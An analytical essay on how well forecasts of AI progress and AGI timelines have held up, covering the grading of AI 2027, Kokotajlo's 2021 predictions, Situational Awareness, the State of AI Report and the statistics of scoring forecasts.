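Superforecasters and subject experts still disagreed substantially about AI's risks after months of structured debate in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, Sarma and colleagues report. The tournament tested whether hearing each other's best arguments would bring their views closer.

The tournament was about risk, so it doesn't directly show that debates about the path to AGI are futile. But forecasts of the path have a similar weakness, since they often depend on what AI will do after it passes human ability, which nobody has seen. Two people can fully understand each other's arguments and still start from different beliefs about how unusual the future will probably be.

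The reaction to METR's report on Anthropic suggests that new evidence has more effect, but most people change their views slowly. Over nine months of rapid AI progress, 74% of LEAP's repeat participants stayed within one point of their first rating, while 15% moved more than a point higher and 11% more than a point lower.

### Shared friends, data and funders

Sarma and colleagues argue that the move towards earlier dates is a stronger signal because surveys, prediction markets and models all show it independently. They also warn that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, which can lead them to make the same mistakes. This weakens their first argument, which depends on the forecasts being independent.

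Statistics offers a simple way to see how much this could matter. Suppose *n* forecasters are equally accurate and the correlation between any two people's errors is *r*. Averaging their forecasts is then only as good as averaging this many independent ones:

n / [1 + (n − 1)r].

If *r*, the correlation between forecasters' errors, is 0.3, a hundred forecasters are only as informative as about three independent ones, and adding thousands more would never raise that above 1/0.3, or about 3.3. Even if *r* is 0.1, the 2,778 respondents to Grace's survey are equivalent to only about ten independent people. Nobody knows the real correlation, but a large sample can't remove an error that most of its members share.

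Many of the best-known forecasters have close links. Alexander writes that the monthly dinners of Grace's team became a hub of the Bay Area AI scene, and he later co-wrote *AI 2027*. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, built an influential model for Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder now called Coefficient Giving. The model forecast when AGI would arrive by comparing the growth of compute with estimates of the human brain's computing power. Open Philanthropy also published Tom Davidson's later model of takeoff, which extends Cotra's approach. Forecasts from these models are therefore not fully independent.

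AI Impacts rejects the idea that it would slant its survey to please funders, arguing that money for such work has been easy to find. This reasonably answers a charge of deliberate bias, but funders also choose which questions and researchers to support, so a field could lean one way even if every researcher were honest.

Forecasters who share contacts don't always agree. Cotra, Kokotajlo and Narayanan all gave feedback on RAND's review, but Narayanan disagrees with Kokotajlo about nearly everything after the next few years. Shared data may be a bigger problem, because the AI Futures Project's models, Redwood Research's test of Anthropic's prediction and LEAP's questions all use METR's measurements. The forecasts revised after METR's November report therefore count as little more than one piece of evidence.

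RAND's review may add another shared source of error, because large language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic wrote most of its text. The human team checked the citations and found no consistent bias, but acknowledged that the models might share blind spots. As more people use the same few models to write and check forecasts, opinions that look independent could increasingly come from similar training data.

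### Forecasts that change what they predict

In 1965 Gordon Moore, later a co-founder of Intel, observed that the number of components on a chip was doubling at a regular rate. Chip companies came to treat Moore's Law as a schedule. The US industry association built its technology roadmaps around it, and each company knew it would fall behind if it missed the pace. In an interview quoted by Sarma and colleagues, Moore said that such a trend "becomes more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy".

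A forecast of AGI could help make itself come true by attracting money and researchers. To use invented numbers, suppose AGI needs ten times today's compute. If companies double their compute every year, they reach it in about 3.3 years. If a forecast of AGI within two years persuades investors to pay for a fourfold increase each year, they reach it in about 1.7. The forecast would then be right only because investors believed it and paid for the extra compute.

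This has limits. Everyone in the chip industry could count components and plan the next step, but nobody has a comparable roadmap for AI that learns on the job. If LeCun and Sutton are right that an important idea is missing, investors who believe in AGI can fund the search for that idea but can't guarantee that anyone will find it. A forecast might even delay AGI if it led companies to spend everything on the wrong method.

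Publishing a forecast can also make it wrong. The AI Futures Project publishes its dates partly to persuade governments to slow AI down. If that works, AGI will arrive later than forecast and the project will look mistaken. Its dates now assume no deliberate slowdown, so they are hard to compare with LEAP's, because a LEAP expert who answers 2050 may expect the technology to be difficult or governments to stop it for a decade.

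## How past forecasts of the path have scored

Nobody can score a forecast of AGI in 2040 until AGI arrives or 2040 passes. So in 2012, when Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala studied 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive, they could mostly only look for patterns. More than a third of the predictions put it 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. The experts' dates looked much like those of non-experts and those in older predictions that had already failed.

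A forecast of the path to AGI is easier to check than a forecast of its arrival date alone, because it includes events expected before AGI. *AI 2027* predicts benchmark scores, company revenues and government decisions for particular months, many of which have passed.

### How to grade a story

A grader first picks out the claims that events could contradict, such as "agents will score 85% on this benchmark by mid-2025", rather than vague ones such as "AI agents will become more useful". The grader then decides what would count as true and which data to use, marks each claim, and combines the marks into a score.

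The score for yes-or-no claims can be the share that came true. Numerical claims also show how fast events are moving compared with the scenario. If revenue reaches some level after six months in the scenario and after eight in reality, the pace is 6 ÷ 8, or 75%. Someone who thinks the scenario has the right steps but the wrong speed can then adjust its remaining dates to that pace.

Forecasts that give probabilities need another scoring method, because an event with a 60% chance often doesn't happen. The usual one is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A 60% forecast of something that doesn't happen scores 0.36, while a 7% forecast of something that does happen scores 0.86.

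### *AI 2027* after ten months

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their team's scenario on its predictions for 2025. They checked 15 numerical predictions and went through the text almost sentence by sentence. They estimated that events were moving at about 65% of the scenario's pace.

| Measure | In the story | In reality |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems | Rises from 72% to 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
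| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company's valuation | Reaches $500 billion in June 2025 | Reached it by October 2025 |
| Compute | Grows quickly | Mostly on pace, but probably no training run much larger than GPT-4.5's |
| AI's speed-up of software research | Rises during 2025 | Ended 2025 about where the story began |

Other forecasters made some of the same mistakes. Respondents to an AI Digest survey expected a top score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of 2025, but the best score was 81%. They also expected about half the revenue that AI companies went on to earn. The survey was partly meant to track whether the world was heading the way *AI 2027* describes, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*.

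In the story, AI goes from full coding automation to superintelligence during 2027, roughly 21 to 33 months after publication in April 2025. At 65% of that pace, the period would start 21 ÷ 0.65 ≈ 32 months after publication, in December 2027, and end 33 ÷ 0.65 ≈ 51 months after, in July 2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo thought these dates were somewhat early because they expected compute and research staff to grow more slowly in future. Allowing for that, they estimated mid-2028 to mid-2030.

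The 65% figure depends on how Lifland and Kokotajlo combined the 15 predictions. They first grouped the predictions into categories, so that compute counted only once. Seven of the predictions were about compute, which was mostly on pace, so a plain average gives 75%. The same data can therefore give quite different dates.

| How the items are combined | Pace | Coding automation | Superintelligence |
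|---|---|---|---|
| By category, lowest result | 58% | April 2028 | January 2030 |
| By category, headline figure | 65% | December 2027 | July 2029 |
| Average of the 15 items | 75% | August 2027 | December 2028 |
| Median of the 15 items | 84% | May 2027 | July 2028 |

Grouping by category makes sense here because the team was fairly sure how much compute companies would buy, but much less sure what it would enable AI to do. The grouping also produced a less flattering grade, which suggests the team didn't choose the weights to look good. But nobody had fixed the weights in April 2025, so a less scrupulous grader could have picked whichever row gave the grade they wanted.

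The result for time horizons was even more ambiguous, because it depended on which prediction was used. Horizons were growing at 104% of the pace in a typical run of the original model that matched the scenario's dates, but at only 66% of the pace in the team's published graph, which contained an error. A reader who had seen only the graph could reasonably insist on the 66% figure.

### Was the story weeks late or years late?

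*Checking in on AI-2027*, an outside check from October 2025, had been much more favourable. It concluded that the August predictions had come true in September, "weeks, not months" late. It reported that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 82% on SWE-bench Verified and 62% on a test of ordinary computer use, for which the scenario had predicted 65%.

Readers disputed both numbers. The 82% came from letting the model make many attempts in parallel and choosing among them, which the forecasters probably hadn't had in mind. The computer-use score came from a revised test, on which some models did better than on the original and others worse. One reader recalculated the rates of improvement and thought the evidence pointed to "ai-2029 or even later".

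They also disagreed about what a short delay meant. If something predicted to take four months takes five, it is only a month late, but it has taken 25% longer than predicted. If everything else in the story also takes 25% longer, an event predicted for 21 months away will come about five months late. A one-month error on a four-month forecast is weak evidence either way, though, because benchmark scores jump when companies release new models.

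After the February grading, critics focused on how much AI speeds up AI research. The whole scenario depends on this speed-up, and the AI Futures Project itself estimated that it had progressed at only 17% of the predicted pace. A critic could fairly say that the 65% came largely from less important measures, such as revenue and data centres.

Kokotajlo replied that the speed-up had grown about as quickly as he expected, but from a lower starting point. For example, the story might have AI speeding up research by 30% at the start of a year and 50% at the end, while the true figures are 10% and 30%. The growth is the same, but by December the world has only reached the story's starting point, so its pace looks like zero. The AI Futures Project said the grade was arguably too harsh because METR's trial, in which AI slowed developers down, had not come out when the team chose its starting value.

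This is a good defence of the rate of change, but the team still misjudged how useful AI was in early 2025. That should have been easier to get right than a forecast, because it was already happening.

### The later grades

The February exercise was a more useful forecast than Kokotajlo's own median at the time, which was 2029. Adjusted for slower growth in compute and staff, the exercise put full coding automation in mid-2028. Seven weeks later, Kokotajlo and colleagues reported that he had moved his median for an automated coder to mid-2028.

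In August the AI Futures Project graded the story again and estimated a pace of 70–90%, up from 65%. Part of the rise may come from grading a different set of predictions rather than from faster progress. The team dropped the old benchmark predictions, including the SWE-bench one that had gone badly, but it also dropped compute predictions for late 2025, which had gone fairly well.

The biggest numerical error was in forecasting how much attention the public would pay to AI. The team had tied the forecast to one survey, which showed no change, although AI seemed much more prominent than a year earlier. The team wondered whether it should have chosen a better measure. That may be right, but forecasters are often tempted to blame the measure when a prediction fails.

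The story was more clearly wrong about China's government, which it predicted would merge the country's AI projects and make compute a top priority by mid-2026. The AI Futures Project admitted that it would probably have heard if this had happened. The story was closer on China's technical lag, predicting about six months when one analysis found about seven. The AI Futures Project also judged that Anthropic and OpenAI were less secure than OpenBrain is in the story, since neither was secure against today's AI agents.

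Revenue has since grown well beyond what the scenario forecast. In the scenario, the largest AI company has revenue of $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic's was around $65 billion, according to Todd (2026) in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*.

METR then estimated Anthropic's pace, and in November Lifland and colleagues calculated that, if the estimate was right, AI's contribution to progress was five months ahead of the scenario. Critics had used this measure against the scenario in the spring, but it was now one of the scenario's best results. The team had spent 2025 moving away from its own scenario, but later events were closer to it.

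Other measures still lag. A model run matching the scenario's dates has AI completing tasks of about three working weeks, or 120 hours, at an 80% success rate by the end of 2026. Todd's forecast of six hours for the same date seems to be on track. Reaching 120 hours from six would take log₂ 20 ≈ 4.3 doublings, or about 17 months at four months each. The scenario is therefore five months late on the speed of research and about 17 months early on time horizons, and an average would not accurately describe either.

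### Kokotajlo's 2021 forecast of 2026

*AI 2027* got so much attention partly because of "What 2026 Looks Like", an essay Kokotajlo wrote in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. The essay goes through the following five years one at a time. His later co-author Scott Alexander joked in *Introducing AI 2027* that Kokotajlo "got it all right", and then listed some of the exceptions.

In early 2026 Kokotajlo went through the essay with the editor Clara Collier, who reports in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (Collier, 2026) that its technical predictions had done very well. He had expected AI companies to earn enough in 2023 to cover training runs costing more than $100 million. By 2025, he expected them to focus less on making models bigger and more on letting them work longer before answering. He anticipated reasoning models and agents, which he called "notes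 to self" and "bureaucracies", and named 2026 as the year of the AI assistant.

His main errors were about society and about physical industry:

- He expected a flood of AI propaganda, and later said he had "basically missed this".
- He expected political and religious groups to split off into separate internets, which they didn't.
- He thought new factories would end the chip shortage in 2024, but it got worse.
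- He expected American limits on chip exports to China in 2024. They came in 2022.

He was also too cautious in some forecasts. He predicted that hundreds of millions of people would regularly talk to chatbots by 2026, but he now puts the number in the billions.

Kokotajlo was right about agents, but partly for the wrong reason. He expected companies to train language models on games such as Diplomacy, which combines strategy with negotiation. Companies did train language models with reinforcement learning, but on coding, mathematics and web research. Someone who relied on his reasoning in 2021 would have watched game-playing systems and seen little sign of the agents that followed.

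One accurate essay is weaker evidence of skill than it looks, because people remember the forecasts that came true. If a hundred people had written detailed stories in 2021, the best would look impressive even if they had all been guessing. Kokotajlo says he was somewhat lucky with the exact years. *AI 2027* is a better test because readers have followed it since it was published. Its forecasts have also been fairly accurate, though over a shorter period.

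Nardo (2026) points out in *Forecasting alpha is running out* that both scenarios did better on technology than on politics. Extrapolating trends works well for compute or benchmark scores, but there is no trend to extrapolate for how voters will react to job losses or whether the United States and China will negotiate. Nardo thinks such questions will increasingly determine what happens with AI, which would make past success a poorer guide to future accuracy.

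### Aschenbrenner and the *State of AI Report*

*Situational Awareness* makes bigger claims than either of Kokotajlo's scenarios, and fewer of them can be checked yet. A forum post in mid-2026, two years after the essays came out, graded eight of the claims.

| Claim | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Models outperform college graduates at knowledge work by 2025 or 2026 | On track |
| Compute and algorithms each improve about threefold a year | On track |
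| Investment heads towards a trillion dollars | On track, and faster than predicted |
| Open models fade, leaving the US with a lasting advantage | Wrong |
| AI can do an AI researcher's job by 2027 | Open |
| The US government starts an AGI project by 2027 or 2028 | Open |
| An intelligence explosion follows in 2027–29 | Too early |
| Superintelligence gives a decisive advantage in the 2030s | Too early |

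The score is three out of four, but two of the three successes concern AI's inputs rather than its outputs. The claims that make the essays alarming are all in the bottom half of the table. The one failure matters because Aschenbrenner's case for locking down the companies assumes that secrets can preserve a lead.

The verdict on open models depends on how one reads the prediction. Open models haven't faded, since they are close behind the leaders. But the best models are still proprietary, and one reader thought investors' enthusiasm showed that secrecy still had value. The grader responded that the verdict would change if the gap exceeded 18 months for two generations of models.

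The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of the industry, has the longest regular record. It has graded 69 of its own predictions, made between 2018 and 2025, as 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses, a success rate of 48%, or 57% if partial hits count as half. Each prediction has a deadline of about a year, and its wording never changes after publication.

A rate near 50% is better than it sounds because most of the predictions are about unusual events, such as a particular takeover collapsing. Someone who predicted every year that nothing unusual would happen would score higher but tell readers less. Many of the failed predictions came true later. In 2023, the *State of AI Report* predicted that somebody would spend more than $1 billion training a single model within a year, which happened after the deadline.

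Partial hits need more care because the people who made the predictions also decide which ones deserve half credit. Of the ten predictions from 2025, two were hits, five were partial hits and three were misses. The score is 20% if only full hits count and 45% with half credit, so more than half of the higher score depends on the graders' leniency. The *State of AI Report* advises readers to be suspicious of partial hits, and gives a reason for every verdict so that readers can disagree.

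Its results offer some support for Nardo's claim about politics. With half credit, predictions up to the 2024 edition scored 75% on industry, 63% on research, and 38% each on geopolitics and investment. But only four predictions were about geopolitics, and if one of the two misses had been a hit, that score would have been 63%, the same as research. Predictions about policy scored 67%, which doesn't fit the pattern.

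### Bold individuals and cautious panels

Whether people have expected too much or too little from AI depends on whose forecasts one looks at. Each year on LessWrong, jessicata reviews a selection of predictions. Of the 11 about 2025 that she could settle, one was correct, one was partly correct and nine were false or probably false. Eight of those nine were overestimates, including Elon Musk's claim that AI would probably be smarter than any single person in 2025, and an online commentator's claim that an improved version of the agent Manus would replace half of all white-collar jobs within six months.

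AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) found much the same. It collects the "loudest" predictions. Of the five it had settled by August, only the prediction that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 came true.

Benjamin Todd, who wrote an influential 2025 article on whether AGI might arrive by 2030, reached the opposite conclusion in October 2026. He looked instead at large groups of forecasters, including the LEAP panel, on which he sits, and found that nearly all of them had predicted slower progress than occurred.

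| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025, and 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Time horizon at 80% success | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
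| OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |

Todd's forecasts for the two benchmarks were higher than most of the panel's, so the typical panellist missed by even more. He thinks he made two mistakes. He didn't know whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, so he often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misread low scores. A model that goes from 2% to 4% has doubled its score, and the equivalent next step is from 10% to 20%, not from 10% to 12%.

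People who run evaluations also underestimated AI progress. A METR employee had expected that at the end of 2026 AI agents would still fail about half the time at tasks that take people 24 hours. By early 2026, when the employee published *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, 24 hours already looked too low. Claude Opus 4.6 could at least sometimes solve 14 of the 19 tasks in METR's test set that were estimated to take people more than eight hours.

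Forecasters made their largest errors about mathematics. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning Olympiad gold by 2025, and subject experts gave it 8.6%. Google DeepMind's system reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025, with 35 points out of 42. In December 2024, AI Impacts asked more than 1,000 AI researchers when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems. According to Todd, their median answer was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI-produced solution to a Millennium problem.

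Todd gave AI a 7% chance of solving a Millennium problem by the end of 2027. jessicata's list includes a forecaster who gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's reasoning models would solve one in 2025, which she correctly marked false. But judged by when OpenAI published its solution, his forecast was off by about nine months, and the median researcher's was off by about 28 years. Counting hits and misses hides that difference. Brier scores, where lower is better, show some of it, with 0.36 for the 60% forecast and 0.86 for Todd's.

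The findings of jessicata and Todd appear to conflict mostly because their forecasters were selected differently. People who make striking predictions about next year tend to be unusually optimistic about AI, as jessicata acknowledges. People who join a panel have to answer every question they are given, and many give cautious answers. Todd thinks company leaders were only slightly too optimistic. His rule of thumb is that whatever they expect in six months will take between six and 18 months.

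He and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effects on economic growth or employment by now. A forecaster could therefore have expected far slower progress in mathematics than occurred and still have been roughly right about jobs, much as Kapoor and Narayanan would expect.

### Did AI write 90% of the code?

Dario Amodei's prediction that AI would soon be writing 90% of code is on both lists of misses, but people still disagree about what he meant. Jessicata rejected lines of code as a measure, because a simple script can produce millions of worthless ones. A reader replied that "90% of the code" naturally refers to lines, and that Amodei probably meant economically useful code because he was discussing jobs. The choice of company also matters, because firms doing routine work might use AI for a larger share of their code than Anthropic does, though Anthropic has more reason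 to use its own product.

If the true share was 30%, a prediction missed on all of these readings, but if it was 80%, whether it missed depends on the reading. Redwood Research avoided this problem with Anthropic's forecast of powerful AI by writing down, before the deadline, what would count as the forecast coming true.

Vague wording can also improve a forecaster's score. *AI 2027* says that in 2025 "AIs function more like employees", and Lifland and Kokotajlo marked that passage of their own scenario as fairly accurate because coding agents were spreading quickly. Sam Altman made nearly the same prediction, that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025, but the AI Forecast Ledger marked it as a miss because its standard was closer to AI doing people's jobs.

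### A sceptic's record

Sceptics seldom appear on these lists, because predictions that something won't happen attract less press. Gary Marcus, an exception, predicted that in 2025 no AI system would solve more than four of the tasks in his bet with the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage. One task was to write 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description. Of the 11 predictions Jessicata graded, this was the only one she marked fully correct. One reader thought that Claude Opus 4.5 could probably manage the coding task, but that would still leave it well short of the five needed to prove Marcus wrong.

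Marcus did much worse on mathematics. According to Todd, Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was one of the few people in July 2025 to foresee how far AI would get with open problems. Marcus called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy". Marcus attached no probability to this dismissal, but it has to count as a miss if Musk's claims about superhuman AI do.

Marcus's third prediction, that domestic robots in 2026 would be "all demo and very little product", can't be scored until the year ends in a few weeks. He has one hit and one miss so far, which is far too few to compare his record with Kokotajlo's.

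Sceptics also have an advantage under yearly grading. Suppose someone predicts every January that AI won't solve a given problem that year, and AI solves it in the tenth year. The sceptic has been right nine times out of ten, but anyone who relied on those forecasts would have been unprepared for the year that mattered. An optimist who predicted success every year would have been right only once. A fair grader would ask both of them for a date, or for a probability that changes from year to year.

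### What a good score can hide

Some predictions are so easy that getting them right is little evidence of forecasting skill. *AI 2027* describes companies training their models on a written specification of how they should behave, and Lifland and Kokotajlo noted that this was already true when they published it. A reader of the October check pointed out that even a strong sceptic would probably have made errors no bigger than the scenario's for mid-2025. Another said their own technical expectations would not differ much from the scenario's until the start of 2027, when automated research begins to speed itself up. Most of the items graded so far therefore can't show whether the scenario or that reader is right.

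The steps in a story also depend on each other. If a training run finishes six months late, the model, the revenue from it and the research it speeds up may all be late too, and a grader would then count four errors that share one cause. If the correlation between predictions is 0.5, 15 of them carry about as much information as two independent ones, by the same formula that applies to forecasters who share their mistakes.

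Building a scenario from the most likely next step each time makes it too fast. If each of five consecutive steps has a 60% chance of taking two months and a 40% chance of taking six, the scenario would allow two months for every step, or ten months in total. But the chance that all five go that quickly is 0.6⁵, or about 8%, and the average total is 18 months. Lifland replied to this criticism that the team didn't work so mechanically and also considered whether the whole path looked plausible. Alexander described *AI 2027* as something like an 80th-percentile fast scenario, so most of its authors expected progress at somewhat less than 100% of the scenario's pace.

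A prediction can be correct but rest on the wrong cause, as Kokotajlo's did about game-playing agents. The scenario's forecast of the pace of research may be another example. If Tadepalli is right that extra computing power for experiments explains much of Anthropic's acceleration, the scenario got the speed roughly right but overstated AI's contribution to it.

Policy makes forecasts for the next few years even harder to grade. The AI Futures Project's dates now assume no deliberate slowdown, and the team admitted that before August it hadn't been clear about this, even internally. The assumption is reasonable for forecasters who want a slowdown, but it also gives them an excuse if their dates prove wrong. Smaller delays, such as a few months of extra safety testing, could cause long arguments about whether the assumption still held.

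Self-grading has so far been less of a problem than one might expect. The scenario's authors gave themselves a lower grade in February than an outsider had given them in October. But in August they also chose which of their own predictions to drop, a conflict of interest an outsider wouldn't have had.

### What a fair test would need

Comparing *AI 2027* with other forecasts requires rival forecasters to answer the same questions before anyone knows the results. One reader of the October check wanted someone to write an equally detailed but much slower scenario running through 2028, to judge whether *AI 2027* has done better than other forecasts. Kokotajlo and colleagues had planned to offer thousands of dollars in prizes for the best alternative scenarios.

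The forecasters would give probabilities, so that a cautious 60% and a confident 95% got different scores. They would agree at the start on the data, the weights and an outside judge. For questions that depended on policy, each forecaster would define a slowdown, estimate its probability, and give one answer for a world with a slowdown and another for a world without one. They would also need questions about causes, such as how much of a company's progress came from AI and how much from extra chips. The companies would have to give the judge figures they now keep secret.

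Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil have come close to the first of these conditions. In their November discussion with Patel, Erdil gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029, and Kokotajlo gave more than 50%. We can treat Kokotajlo's figure as exactly 50% and consider someone who trusts the two men equally. If the explosion happens by then, that person's trust in Kokotajlo's view should rise to 71%, because the odds favour him by 0.5 to 0.2. If it doesn't, their trust in Erdil's view should rise only to 62%, because the odds favour him by 0.8 to 0.5.

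So even the biggest question between them wouldn't settle who is the better forecaster, and the answer might not come until the end of 2028. Several smaller questions could give stronger evidence. If ten unrelated questions each favoured the same person by 1.6 to 1, together they would favour him by about 110 to 1. Questions about AI are never entirely unrelated, so the real figure would be lower, but many of them could be resolved during 2027. Erdil has already made two such forecasts, about Steam games and about robots folding laundry at roughly human speed. To make these useful for comparison, Kokotajlo would have to put a probability on the same two events, and they would have to agree on who measures the robots' speed.
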